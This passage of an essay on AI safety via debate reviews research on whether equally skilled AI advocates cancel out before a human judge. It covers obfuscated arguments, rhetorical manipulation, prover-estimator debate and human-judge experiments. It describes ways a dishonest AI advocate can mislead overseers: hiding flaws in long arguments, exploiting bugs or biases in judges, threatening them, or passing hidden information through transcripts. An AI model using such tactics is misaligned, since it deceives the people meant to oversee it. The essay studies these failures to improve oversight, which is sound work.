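Some researchers split the ratings, which recovers part of the information lost in the average. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) reports one rating for each advocate when it argues for correct answers and another when it argues for incorrect ones. The difference measures how much being right helps. It was larger for more persuasive advocates, as it would be in the illustration if the reasons grew faster than the manipulation. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) applies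 the same method to more kinds of question, and the advocates' ratings differed much less on some of them. An advocate's rating therefore depends on the kind of question as well as on the advocate.

Whether two advocates are equally skilled also depends on the judge. *Can LLMs Beat Humans in Debating* (2024) describes an arena in which AI systems and people debate 66 motions from Chinese debating competitions. The arena has two separate sets of ratings, one based on an AI judge's verdicts and the other on those of experienced human reviewers. Advocates who are equal before one judge may be unequal before another, so "equally skilled" has a definite meaning only relative to a judge or a population of judges.

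Even two copies of one model may not be equally skilled in a particular debate. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, asked four AI models for their own views on moral dilemmas and disputed opinions, and kept the 145 questions on which the models answered consistently. The models then debated these questions with a weaker model as judge. All four had higher ratings when arguing for the view they had already given. If two copies share a view, the copy that has to oppose it may be the weaker advocate.

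The best advocate, OpenAI's o3, was rated 98 points above the second best, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, which by the formula gives it about a 64% chance of winning a debate between them. Yet the judge's choice of position depended much less on who argued for it. In debates where both sides wrote their arguments simultaneously, the judge heard each question 24 times, with different advocates and in different orders, and on average picked the same position 84.5% of the time. Carro and colleagues suggest that the judge's prior beliefs played a large part, and they may be right. But the judge could also have been consistent because one position was stronger, or because the judge favored the rhetoric used for one side. These questions have no answer key, so we can't tell from the consistency which of the three was responsible.

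### Persuasion as a contest

Economists use *contest functions*, formulas that calculate each side's chance of winning from both sides' efforts. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya list applications including lobbying, conflict and sports. The best-known formula, which Gordon Tullock applied to lobbying in 1980, depends on the ratio of the efforts. In its simplest form, a side that supplies 10 units of effort against 9 wins 10/19 of the time, or about 53%. Hirshleifer's *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions* (1989) compares ratio formulas with formulas that depend on the difference between the efforts.

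The choice between a ratio model and a difference model matters a great deal for superhuman advocates. If efforts rise from 10 against 9 to 100 against 90, the stronger side's chances stay at 53% when its odds equal the ratio of efforts. They rise from 52% to 73% when each unit of difference adds 0.1 to the log-odds.

The illustration's most alarming numbers arise because it assumes the judge responds to the difference between the two advocates' pushes. If the judge responded to the ratio instead, the advocates' shared skill would not affect the verdict. With openness of 1.0 and 1.2, A would win about 58% of the time at every level of skill. The merits would win whenever *R* exceeded the logarithm of *vB*/*vA*, here about 0.18. Someone who expects equal advocates to cancel out would therefore need to know whether people respond to the ratio or the difference.

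Skaperdas and Vaidya (2009), in *Persuasion as a Contest*, give some reason to expect ratios to matter. They derive a formula of Tullock's kind by modeling a court that hears a plaintiff and a defendant and revises its belief by Bayes' rule, the standard method of updating a probability on new evidence. The court responds to the ratio between the strengths of the two sides' evidence. In support, they cite psychological research suggesting that people perceive brightness and loudness more by ratios than by differences. Weighing a moral argument is very different from perceiving brightness, though they also cite work extending the idea to attitudes and opinions.

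In their model, each side's evidence gets stronger as it spends more, and the side with the truth gets stronger evidence for the same money. The court takes all of it at face value and never asks who paid for it. When both sides spend the same amount, the spending cancels, and

odds of guilt = prior odds of guilt × *t*/(1 − *t*),

where *t* measures how far the truth favors a guilty verdict, with 0.5 as neutral. Both sides can therefore greatly increase their spending without changing the court's belief. But the prior remains as well as the truth. If the court starts at 30% and the defendant is guilty, with *t* = 0.6, it ends at only 39%. It passes 50% only if *t* is above 0.7.

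A court that convicts whenever its belief exceeds 50% will acquit this guilty defendant every time, however much both sides spend. Skaperdas and Vaidya also consider contestants who don't know the court's prior and think every value equally likely. These contestants would expect the plaintiff to win 60% of the time, whatever the court's actual prior.

The spending cancels because the court is equally sensitive to both sides' evidence. Skaperdas and Vaidya let the court overweight one side's evidence by a fixed factor, but that acts like a prior leaning and doesn't grow with effort. If the court were more sensitive to each increase in one side's evidence, and evidence could be arbitrarily strong, the log-odds would gain an extra term equal to the difference between the two sensitivities times the logarithm of the shared effort. This term has the same form as the manipulation term in the illustration,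 so even under a ratio formula, a judge's different responses to the two sides can outweigh the merits.

Another contest model has a built-in ceiling. Each side either finds a piece of favorable evidence or finds nothing, and more effort only raises its chance of finding some. Skaperdas, Toukan and Vaidya (2016), in *Difference-Form Persuasion Contests*, show that when both sides make the same effort and the audience sets an even standard of proof, the side with the more powerful evidence wins with probability

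1/2 + 1/2 × *h*(1 − *h*) × (difference in the power of the evidence),

where *h* is each side's chance of finding something. If the difference is 0.4, the stronger side wins 55% of the time when *h* is one half, 52% when *h* is 90%, and barely more than half when *h* is 99%.

Its advantage fades because it comes only from cases in which one side finds evidence and the other doesn't. When both find something, the model assumes that the audience returns to its prior belief. If both advocates were skilled enough to always find something, the judge would keep her prior belief, even if one side had much better evidence.

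Skaperdas and Vaidya also consider a version in which the truth makes evidence easier to find. Suppose the correct side finds evidence 35% of the time and the wrong side 15%, and both figures double if both sides put in enough effort. If the evidence on each side has a power of 0.8, that effort raises the correct side's chance of winning from 58% to 66%. More effort helps the truth in this version because the wrong side still often finds nothing. That assumption is doubtful for a superhuman advocate, which can probably find something to say for almost any position.

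### Debates without manipulation

Equal advocates can fail to cancel out even if neither can lie or manipulate. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) studies a game called *feature debate*. The world consists of many separate facts, and both advocates know all of them. Each advocate answers a question, then they take turns revealing one fact at a time. The judge can check a revealed fact, so lying doesn't help. After a fixed number of turns, she works out what the revealed facts imply, and the advocate whose answer is closer to her conclusion wins. She starts with accurate beliefs about how likely each fact is and updates them correctly on what she sees, but ignores that the advocates chose what to show her.

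Kovařík and Carey prove that the truth wins if the answer depends on no more facts than each advocate has turns, because the honest advocate can then reveal every relevant fact whatever its opponent does. If the answer depends on even one more fact, the error can be as large as the scale allows.

For example, suppose two advocates debate whether all ten gates of a dam work. All ten do, but the judge starts out thinking each gate has an even chance of working. Each advocate has three turns. The honest one shows her three working gates, while the dishonest one makes irrelevant remarks about the paint. She still gives each of the other seven an even chance, so she puts the chance that all ten work at 1 in 128. The dishonest advocate wins without saying anything false, because its side takes less evidence to defend.

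On other questions, the judge keeps changing her mind. If she is asked whether the number of broken gates is odd, and she thinks breakages are rare, each broken gate revealed will move her from near certainty in one answer to near certainty in the other. The dishonest advocate can also use up its opponent's turns. It might reveal a crack in the dam, which sounds alarming until the honest advocate shows that engineers have repaired it. If explaining the repair takes three facts, the honest advocate needs three turns to answer one.

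Kovařík and Carey also identify questions on which debate does better, including those with independent evidence, where each fact counts for or against an answer regardless of the others. The judge's final log-odds are then her prior log-odds, plus the total strength of the best evidence A has time to present, minus the same total for B. This is nearly the same as the illustration without its manipulation term, except that the merits now include only the evidence that fits into the debate.

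That limit can reverse the verdict. Suppose A has eight reasons worth 0.5 each, B has two worth 1.5 each, and the judge starts undecided. If she heard all ten, she would put the chance that A is right at 73%. If each advocate has only two turns, B presents reasons worth 3.0 in total and A presents reasons worth 1.0, so she puts that chance at 12%. A takes the lead only with a seventh turn. When equally skilled advocates present their best material, the debate will therefore favor the side with a few striking reasons over the side with many modest ones, unless it is long enough. The case for people in later centuries might well consist of many modest reasons.

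Debate also does well when each additional fact can matter only half as much as the one before it. Even if an advocate can reveal only part of a fact in each turn, the error shrinks steadily, and after 16 rounds it is at most one sixteenth of a measure of how much the answer can vary. The advocates can stop well short of revealing everything, but somebody has to know that the remaining facts are minor.

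The judge in these results has accurate starting beliefs. Kovařík and Carey suggest studying a biased judge by giving her mistaken ones. If the advocates have time to reveal every relevant fact, her mistaken beliefs shouldn't matter, because she no longer has to guess any of the facts. If they don't, she relies on those beliefs to guess the rest, and Kovařík and Carey warn that failures they constructed as worst cases might then become normal.

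They also say that their model leaves out some strategies that real advocates could use. A losing advocate might complicate the debate to give chance a larger role. An advocate might also discover a "bug" in the human judge, as a hacker finds one in a program, or try to bribe or threaten her. It wouldn't need the power to keep its promises or carry out its threats, as long as she believed it had that power. If both advocates threatened her with equal skill, she might still find one threat more frightening than the other.

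## Can each advocate expose the other's manipulation?

In the simple model, the merits outweighed manipulation at every level of skill only if rebuttal removed a growing share of the manipulation as the advocates got stronger. Suppose, for example, that the advocate against giving up a tenth of everyone's income remarks that people who support the sacrifice tend to neglect their own children, and the judge feels ashamed of supporting it. To counter this, the other advocate must notice the tactic, explain to the judge how it works, and get her to believe the explanation. The judge must then undo the tactic's effect on her own opinion.

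An equally skilled rival should be good at noticing manipulation, since it could have used the same tactics itself. But it may miss a tactic that works only on one person. A remark about children may wound a judge who has just quarreled with her son and mean nothing to anyone else. Even when the rival notices, its explanation can fail because it takes longer than the manipulation did. An insinuation takes one sentence, while explaining why it is unfair and how it works on people may take a paragraph.

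Convincing the judge is harder, because the accused advocate will deny the charge with equal skill and may make the same charge in return. Even if the judge agrees that the remark was manipulative, she may still feel ashamed. She also can't check whether she has corrected for the remark by the right amount, because she doesn't know what she would have thought without it. If she overcorrects, she may rule against the side with the better reasons because its advocate behaved badly.

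Some invented numbers show why the last two steps matter most. Suppose the rival notices 90% of manipulations and explains 90% of those clearly. The judge believes 70% of the clear explanations and, for each one she believes, removes half of the manipulation's effect. Rebuttal then removes about 28% of the manipulation overall. If both advocates become so skilled that noticing and explaining never fail, the figure rises only to 35%, because the judge hasn't changed. The skill at which the merits lose their lead would then rise from 2.5 without rebuttal to about 3.8.

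Greater skill might also make each advocate's accusations more believable, but it would do the same for the other's denials. A true accusation keeps its advantage when the judge can check it, as she can with a cited study, but she can't look up how a remark affected her feelings.

### Rhetorical tricks in detective debates

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested what happens when one advocate uses rhetorical tricks and the other doesn't. For each of four short detective stories with known solutions, one language model accused the culprit and another accused the innocent suspect whom readers had most often thought guilty. Each advocate spoke three times, first retelling the facts, then arguing for its accusation, and finally rebutting its opponent's. The researchers told both to stick to the facts of the story.

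Each story had one plain debate and sixteen in which one side used one of four manipulation techniques. Each technique appeared in two versions for the true side and two for the false side, which made 68 debates across all the stories. The researchers paid 369 people to read one debate each and choose the guilty suspect, with a 50-cent bonus for choosing correctly.

| Technique | What the advocate did | Shift toward its side, in points (95% interval) | Readers who later identified the manipulated side |
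|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Kept returning to an early fact as the yardstick for everything else | 9.2 (−2.4 to 20.4) | 32% |
| Fallacy | Used flawed reasoning, such as a false choice between two options | 7.1 (−3.9 to 18.0) | 24% |
| Jargon | Described ordinary facts in legal or technical language | 7.2 (−3.9 to 17.8) | 28% |
| Verbosity | Spoke at greater length and added another reason | 11.1 (−0.8 to 22.3) | 35% |

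Taken together, the techniques shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points toward the side that used them, with a 95% interval of 2.9 to 14.2. No single technique had a statistically significant effect, which is unsurprising because only 72 to 76 people read debates of each type. The four estimates are too imprecise to rank the techniques.

The overall estimate comes mainly from comparing the two kinds of manipulated debate. The first speaker won 67% of readers when it used a technique and 50% when its opponent used one, and half of that difference is 8.6 points. But among the 72 people who read a plain debate, 71% chose the first speaker, so manipulation by the first speaker didn't raise its share. This may be chance, because so few people read plain debates, and speaking first was already a large advantage in this study. Still, the evidence that manipulation helps the second speaker is stronger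 than the evidence that it helps the first.

The readers also had great difficulty with the stories themselves. The culprit was chosen by 37 of 72 readers in the plain debates and 153 of 297 in the manipulated ones. Both rates are just over 51%, and guessing would have produced 50%. So the study measured the effect of manipulation on judges who can barely tell which case is better, and the same push should matter less to judges who can. The push was about 0.37 on the log-odds scale of the simple model. For a judge who would otherwise rule for the better side 90% of the time, a push of that size toward the worse side would reduce the rate to about 86%.

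The verbosity result raises a different problem because that version gave the advocate an additional relevant reason as well as more words. One reader of a verbose debate said the favored side was more persuasive because it mentioned a suspect's baggy suit, whose large pockets could have hidden a stolen necklace. That reader was responding to a fact about the case, though a misleading one, so some of the verbosity effect, the largest estimated, may not be manipulation.

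### Did spotting the manipulation help?

After choosing a suspect, the participants said whether either side had seemed biased, meaning that its style, presentation or reasoning might sway a judge. Of the 297 who had read a manipulated debate, 55% said they had noticed some bias, compared with 49% of those who had read a plain one. Only 30% of the readers of manipulated debates correctly identified the side that had used a technique, and 11% identified the technique.

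People who identified the manipulated side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other participants. This supports the case for cancelling, since it suggests that judges discount manipulation when they notice it. However, participants identified the manipulated side after giving their verdicts, and ruling against a side may have made them more likely to call it biased.

Noticing didn't make their verdicts more accurate either. Readers who identified the manipulated side chose the culprit 52% of the time, compared with 51% for the others. The manipulated side was right in half of the debates, so a judge who marks down whichever advocate used a trick will sometimes mark down the side that is right. To benefit from exposure, she has to set the trick aside and weigh the rest of that side's case. Participants who said they already knew the technique used in their debate were just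 as likely to choose the side that used it.

A dishonest advocate can exploit false alarms. If about half of the readers of a plain debate already think they have seen bias, the advocate can accuse an honest opponent of manipulation and expect many judges to agree.

The researchers showed each manipulated debate to six AI models, kept it only if at least one model moved toward the manipulated side and none moved away, and rewrote any that failed. The 8.6 points therefore describe tricks that had already worked on some judge, and an unscreened trick would probably have less effect. I don't think this seriously limits what the study can tell us about superhuman advocates, since they would also select what works, especially after training against a judge.

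The other, more important limit is that Liu and colleagues rewrote one side's speeches to include a technique but left the other side's speeches as they were in the plain debate. The rival disputed the accusation, but it never told the judge that its opponent was offering a false choice or hiding a weak point behind technical language. No debate had tricks on both sides. The study shows that an ordinary opposing case doesn't stop manipulation from working, and that unaided judges rarely identify it. It didn't test whether an advocate can expose manipulation, or whether equal manipulation on both sides cancels out. Researchers could test both by letting the other side reply to the tricks, and by adding debates in which both sides use them.

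Liu and colleagues suggest helping the judge directly, for example by requiring her to assess each side's evidence, logic and replies to objections before giving a verdict, as some legal scholars have proposed for courtroom judges. This could help her undo a trick's effect by turning her attention back to the merits. It has not been tested in AI debate.

### When neither advocate can find the flaw

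Exposure can also fail when an advocate knows that its rival's argument is wrong but can't show where. Barnes and Christiano described this as the *obfuscated arguments* problem in *Debate update* (2020), after running debates between people, many of them about physics. A dishonest advocate builds a long argument in which almost every step is true and the false step is very hard to find.

They illustrate the problem with the enormous number RSA-2048. Quick tests show that it is the product of smaller numbers, but nobody knows which ones. A dishonest advocate claims that it has no such factors, and supports this by stating that there are none below some point and none above it. Its honest rival knows that at least one of these statements is false but can't say which. When the judge picks one to examine, the dishonest advocate splits that range in the same way. If the rival could identify a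 false statement every time, it could find the factors, which is far beyond anyone's computing power.

The honest rival can still say that there is a flaw somewhere, but a dishonest advocate can say the same about an honest argument. Suppose the argument has a thousand steps and the judge has time to check ten. If one step is false, she has a 1% chance of finding it. The other 99% of the time, she sees what she would see if every step were true. One advocate asks her to trust the argument, and the other insists that it contains a mistake that nobody can find.

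Barnes and Christiano think a judge might see through the number example, because the honest advocate could explain that finding factors is much harder than testing for them. They were more worried by the physics debates, where they could build obfuscated arguments for every question they studied. To build one, an advocate chooses a claim that is probably true if its answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. It asserts the claim, argues that the claim supports the answer, and repeats the process with new claims. If the answer is wrong and the claims are independent, the chance that ten such claims are all true is about one in a thousand. So at least one is almost certainly false, but neither advocate knows which.

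Equal skill doesn't protect the judge here, because both advocates lack the same piece of knowledge. Requiring them to write out every step for the judge to check isn't practical either. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that even when an AI's own reasoning is short, the version a person could check may be far too long for the AI to produce.

Barnes and Christiano had more success against other ways of avoiding exposure, such as using an ambiguous phrase and deciding later what it meant. Their remedy is to save a copy of the advocate when it makes a statement, so that its opponent can question the copy later. The copy has no record of which part of the argument the debate went on to examine, so it can't choose the most convenient meaning. The judge can compare the copy's answer with the advocate's herself, which makes the opponent's explanation much easier to believe.

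### Giving probabilities instead of finding the flaw

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, propose changing the rules so that the honest side doesn't have to find the false step. One AI, the *prover*, gives an answer and divides the argument for it into smaller claims. The other, the *estimator*, says how likely each claim is to be true. The prover then picks a claim whose probability it thinks is too high or too low, and says which. They repeat this on that claim until they reach one simple enough for a person to judge. If the prover was right about the direction of the estimator's error, it gains and the estimator loses the same amount.

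Suppose a dishonest prover divides its argument into ten claims, one of which is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator gives each claim a 90% chance of being true. Whichever claim the prover picks is probably true, so the estimator's probability is off by only 10 percentage points. If the prover repeats this, the error shrinks to about one point. The prover can't benefit from hiding a flaw that neither side can find. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can keep a dishonest prover's average gains low in this way, without vastly more computing power than the prover.

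This protection can make it harder for an honest prover to win. Suppose its argument is a chain of ten true steps, all of which must hold. An estimator that gives each step a 90% chance, and treats the steps as independent, would give the whole chain only a 35% chance. Each of the estimator's errors is small, so the prover gains little by pointing to any one of them. The proof that an honest prover can win therefore assumes that the argument is *stable*, meaning that small errors about the separate claims can't greatly change the conclusion. For example, if two thirds of studies find that a drug works, and a sixth of all the studies turn out to be worthless, most of the remaining studies still find that it works.

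The result also requires the prover to know the correct answer to every claim that comes up and the final human judgment to be right. The computation the estimator needs can rise steeply with the number of claims at each stage. In the proof, one term in the upper limit on this computation is 64 for two claims and about a billion for ten, so the prover can't split its argument into many claims at each stage. The original theorem defined stability incorrectly, and three new co-authors found and corrected the error in 2026.

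Barnes, commenting on *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen and Irving's (2025) summary for other researchers, praises the mathematics but says that the method doesn't solve her original examples. She argues that it was always possible to reject every argument that might hide a flaw. The difficulty was to avoid also rejecting honest arguments that are long and fragile, and the new rules still reject those. Irving largely agrees, and both want experiments to find out how often good arguments are stable in practice.

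Moral arguments often need several premises to all be true. The case for the sacrifice might need the judge to accept that people in later centuries matter, that the money would reach them, that it would help them more than it hurt people now, and that nobody living has a stronger claim to it. If she is 80% sure of each premise and treats them as independent, she should be only 41% sure of all four. An estimator could defeat this argument by expressing a little more doubt about each premise, even if every one were true. A better prover would look for several independent arguments for the same conclusion, but it may not find them.

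Irving also assumes that the estimator knows what the prover knows. He suggests using similar models and letting the estimator see the prover's thoughts or the information it was given. This condition is stricter than equal persuasive skill, because two advocates could win equally often before a judge while knowing quite different things, and each could then hide flaws from the other.

The method also does little about the judge's weaknesses. One commenter asked what would happen if people always rated pleasant-sounding claims as likely and unpleasant ones as unlikely. The prover could word its claims to exploit this. If the estimator predicted the human's answers, its probabilities would contradict each other, and if it didn't, it would lose when the human judged the final claim. Irving accepted that systematic human error could break the scheme and called it a big issue. *An alignment safety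 case sketch based on debate*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, likewise lists good human input and a solution to obfuscated arguments as separate requirements.

So far the practical evidence is thin and unfavorable. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained a prover and an estimator on questions about long reading passages, with stronger AI models standing in for the human judge. The two settled into strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or conveyed nothing useful, rather than learning to reason truthfully. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between what the rules reward and what the training method can learn. They may be right, but both models started from one with a billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and before training the estimator sometimes failed even to give a valid probability. They also trained the estimator to make accurate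 predictions rather than to win the game. The failure is a warning about putting the method into practice, but it is weak evidence about what superhuman advocates could do.

### Manipulation without a false claim

All of these methods are meant to detect something false, ambiguous or inconsistent, but an advocate can mislead a judge with true statements alone. In one of the detective stories, a guest steals a diamond necklace at a party. The thief wore pointed heels, which leave marks in the carpet, and an innocent colonel wore a baggy suit with large pockets. An advocate could mislead readers by dwelling on the pockets, a true detail. Among the participants who explained their choice, 29 of the 34 who relied on physical evidence identified the thief, compared with 4 of the 16 who relied on something else. The participants chose what to rely on, so this doesn't prove that redirecting their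 attention would have helped. But a rival could at least tell the judge to look at the carpet, which is the right clue according to the solution.

In Barnes and Christiano's debates, a dishonest advocate could make only correct claims and still create a misleading impression. They now let the rival dispute that impression by asking which answer is better given everything both sides have said. But the judge must then weigh everything together again, which is the step where the manipulation worked.

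*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) raises the related concern that advocates can be honest and obey every rule of the debate while still serving hidden aims, such as passing on information through the transcript. Checking that each statement is true doesn't show why the advocate chose it.

In a moral case, it can be unclear whether there is any manipulation to expose. Suppose the advocate against the sacrifice drops its remark about neglected children and instead accurately describes one real family. The father has a bad back, the daughter has just started piano lessons, and the family spends a tenth of its income on the two. The rival could object that most families would give up less painful things, and the judge could check this. The rival could also describe a family in the year 2500 in the same detail. Both replies help, but neither shows that the first story was a trick.

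The rival can do better if the judge's reaction depends on something she considers irrelevant. Perhaps she cares about the family only because the advocate gave them names. The rival could tell her the same story without the names and ask whether her view has changed. If it has, and she agrees that names shouldn't matter, she has reason by her own standards to discount the story. The rival therefore doesn't need a neutral standard for how much attention the family deserves.

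But suppose she cares about the family because they are alive now. In the detective story, the thief's identity settles whether the pockets deserved so much attention. Here, the advocates are debating how much attention the living deserve, so accusing the other side of misplaced emphasis is just another way of arguing for the sacrifice.

Equally skilled advocates would probably learn to prefer this kind of persuasion. An advocate that expects its rival to expose lies, fake quotations and insults does better without them, which is a benefit of having a rival. But it still gains from whatever the rival can't expose, including the choice of which true things to make vivid. If the judge finds the daughter's piano lessons more moving than anything that might happen in 2500, the rival can point this out, and she can reply that she has thought about it and the lessons matter more to her.

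## Do the judge's prior beliefs decide evenly matched debates?

A judge who hears a good answer to every point may stop trying to follow the debate and keep the opinion she started with. If judges always did this, their prior opinions would predict their verdicts and debates would serve no purpose. Researchers can test this by recording what judges believe before a debate and comparing it with their verdicts. The informative cases are judges who start out wrong, because a judge who starts and ends with the right answer may have either followed the arguments or ignored them.

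### Two copies of one model

For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran five experiments of this kind and kept the answers of 507 people. The questions were about ten scientific and technical developments that few people know much about, such as quantum computers, images of black holes and supersonic aircraft.

Each participant first chose between two general statements, for example that people have built aircraft that fly faster than sound, or that nobody has managed it reliably. They then chose between two narrower statements that fit these general beliefs. In this example, the choices were that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, holding back an existing market, or that the government paid for exploratory research and moved on after concluding that such flights weren't viable.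 Participants rated their confidence from 0 to 100, read a debate between advocates for the two narrower statements, and chose again. In each experiment, roughly half the participants held the false general belief.

Both advocates were copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. They wrote simultaneously for three turns of up to 100 words each and didn't know what the judge believed. In the supersonic debate, the advocate for the true statement cited Concorde, which began commercial service in 1976 and couldn't fly profitable routes across America because of the ban. The other advocate replied, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." A reader who has never heard of Concorde has to decide which advocate is inventing facts.

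Copies of one model are the closest researchers have to equally skilled advocates. They have the same knowledge and skills, so if a judge favors one, the reason must be the side it argues, the order in which the arguments appear, or chance. Carro and colleagues controlled for order by preparing every debate in both orders.

The two copies aren't perfectly matched, though, if models' tendency to argue better for their own opinions extends to facts. The copy defending the false statement had probably learned that it was false. Some of the truth's advantage could then come from that copy arguing less well than it could have, and training an advocate only to win might remove that part of the advantage.

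### What happened to their answers

In the main debate experiment, 41.3% of the 92 participants chose the true statement before the debate and 57.6% chose it afterwards. Carro and colleagues found that this gain was unlikely to be chance. In consultancy, where 80 people questioned a single advocate that argued for either the true or the false statement, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. Two other groups read debates and gave individual verdicts before discussing them with others, so those verdicts also test debate with a single judge. The table includes them, with numbers of people calculated from the published percentages.

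| What participants saw | Right before | Right after | Switched to the right answer | Switched to the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One advocate (80 people) | 51% | 49% | 16 | 18 |
| Debate (92 people) | 41% | 58% | 19 | 4 |
| Debate, before talking it over with other people (127 people) | 52% | 63% | 21 | 7 |
| Debate, before talking it over with two AI models (105 people) | 50% | 54% | 18 | 14 |

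The paper's headline gain of 16 points is the largest of the three. Across all 324 readers of debates, accuracy rose from 48% to 59%, or about ten points. That is probably the better estimate, because the group with the largest gain also started with the lowest accuracy, and a group that starts unusually low tends to improve anyway.

Some people would switch answers without any debate, because people who are guessing may guess differently the second time. But these switches would go in both directions about equally often, as switches did after consultancy. Of the 83 people who changed their answer after a debate, 58 moved to the right answer and 25 to the wrong one, which is good evidence that the debates conveyed something true. The evidence that debate beats consultancy is weaker, because a gap of nine or ten points in final accuracy could easily be chance when one group has only 80 people.

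Consultancy also raised participants' average confidence from 57 to 73, but their accuracy did not improve. Debate raised average confidence from 58 to 68 in the group of 92, and their accuracy also improved.

### Where the wrong verdicts came from

After the main debate experiment, 39 participants (42%) gave the wrong answer. Of these, 35 had given the same answer before reading the debate. The debate led only four to switch from the right answer to the wrong one.

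The debates rarely misled readers but left most of their existing errors in place. Across all 324 readers, 84% of those who started with the right answer kept it, while only 35% of those who started with the wrong answer gave it up. If the verdicts had depended only on the merits, the two groups would have been equally accurate afterward.

With these figures, the simple model gives a rough comparison between the merits and the judge's prior leaning. A chance of 84% has log-odds of about 1.7, and a chance of 35% has log-odds of about −0.6. The midpoint, 0.5, is how far a debate pushed the average judge toward the truth. Each group's distance from the midpoint, about 1.15, is the effect of the judge's first answer. That answer therefore counted for more than twice as much as everything the advocates showed her. The push toward the truth would have had to more than double for most of the mistaken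 judges to change their minds.

This probably overstates the role of bias. People who chose the right answer at the start may have known a little more about aircraft or fusion, which would also help them recognize the better argument. Others may have repeated their first answer minutes later to seem consistent. A control group that read an unrelated text between the two questions would show how often people stick to an answer when they have heard no argument.

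Unlike the judge in the economists' models, these judges also could not verify facts. They read about 300 words from each advocate and were told not to look anything up, so they had little way to tell a real aircraft from an invented one. The result measures how balanced argument affects a judge who can rely only on her own sense of what is plausible, which depends partly on her prior beliefs.

People with the false general belief gained more than those with the true one. The share with the right narrower answer rose from 20% to 44% in the first group and from 62% to 70% in the second. This narrowed the gap between the groups from 42 points to 26, the opposite of what we'd expect if judges simply returned to their priors. But each group has fewer than 50 people, and neither gain is statistically significant on its own.

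Another experiment tested whether a debate changes the underlying belief or only the answer to the debated question. After reading about the ban in the 1970s, for instance, participants had to say whether a crash in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. Someone who had accepted that supersonic airliners existed should have found this easier. Accuracy rose from 50.6% before the debate to 58.4% after it, but with 89 participants that difference is too small to distinguish from guessing.

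### Skeptics and believers on COVID-19

Few people have strong feelings about supersonic aviation, so these debates tested beliefs that were fairly easy to give up. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) chose COVID-19, a subject on which people had already taken sides. From 650 candidates they selected 68 judges, half with mainstream views and half with skeptical ones, and asked them to mark claims from the scientific literature as true or false, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block fewer germs than surgical masks.

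The advocates were two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and each could cite reference sources. Each debate ran for three rounds, and the judge could question either advocate in every round. The judges completed 448 debates and 448 consultancies, in which a single advocate argued for the wrong answer half the time.

Debate raised judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy lowered it slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%. The gain from debate was almost the same for mainstream judges (64.2% to 71.1%) and skeptics (62.0% to 69.0%). Rahman and colleagues report advantages of 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for skeptics, but those figures compare debate with consultancy. They differ because consultancy lowered the mainstream judges' accuracy and raised the skeptics'.

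The equal gains are encouraging, but they don't show that debate can overcome a worldview, because the skeptics started only about two points less accurate than the mainstream judges. Worldview therefore can't have caused many of their mistakes. For example, someone who trusts masks may be just as likely as a skeptic to misjudge the claim about cloth masks.

Adding an opposing advocate blocked most of the harmful persuasion and a good part of the helpful persuasion. In the consultancies, where a single advocate argued to the judge, 75% of judges who started wrong changed their minds when the advocate argued for the truth, and 51% of judges who started right changed theirs when it argued for a falsehood. With two advocates, about 43% of the mainstream judges who started wrong ended up right, and only about 13% of those who started right ended up wrong.

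Equal advocates therefore partly cancelled out, in the sense of leaving the judge where she began, but the truth kept a modest edge. For the mainstream judges, the same calculation as before puts the push toward the truth at about 0.8 and the effect of the judge's first answer at about 1.1. The effect of the first answer is almost the same as in the technology experiments. The push toward the truth is larger, perhaps because the advocates had sources to cite and the judges could ask questions, though the subjects and models also differed.

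One danger is that skilled advocates will tailor their arguments to what a judge already believes. Rahman and colleagues tested this with AI judges instructed to take on the backgrounds and COVID-19 beliefs of the human participants. The judges were right 78.5% of the time when the advocates knew these details and 77.3% when they didn't, so tailoring by both sides seems to have done no harm. However, as an advocate, GPT-4o mainly pointed out conflicting evidence and rarely told stories or tried to build rapport. An advocate trained to win might use a judge's background quite differently.

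### The belief that the AI is usually right

A judge with no opinion about a question may still have a firm opinion about the system answering it. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) studies people who know that an AI is usually but not always correct. Anyone supervising a superhuman system would be in the same position, which makes it very tempting to defer to the system.

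Recchia and colleagues began by re-examining an earlier experiment in which people working with a chatbot had beaten both unaided people and the chatbot alone. On the general-knowledge questions, participants who answered correctly had sent fewer messages on average than those who answered incorrectly (4.5 against 5.6), and those who sent none did best. The researchers suggest that many people answered on their own when they knew the answer and deferred to the chatbot when they didn't. This works well while the person and the chatbot know different things, but it provides no supervision once the AI is better at everything.

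In a preliminary experiment, 192 people then answered four difficult questions each and could consult GPT-3.5. Half of them also saw a very short debate, in which the model argued once for each possible answer. The model alone was right 75% of the time, more often than people who only consulted it (69%) or people who also saw the debates (73%). The debates may have reduced the accuracy people lost by overruling the model, though the difference between 69% and 73% is small.

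The main experiment had no debates. Recchia and colleagues gave 106 freelancers 48 questions each, on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language. For each question, participants read an answer from GPT-4 and then researched the question online. Half also received questions from GPT-4 intended to help them check its answer. The study was large enough to detect an improvement of about four questions in 48, but it found no overall advantage for either group. After their research, both groups were more confident in the AI's answers, even when those answers were wrong.

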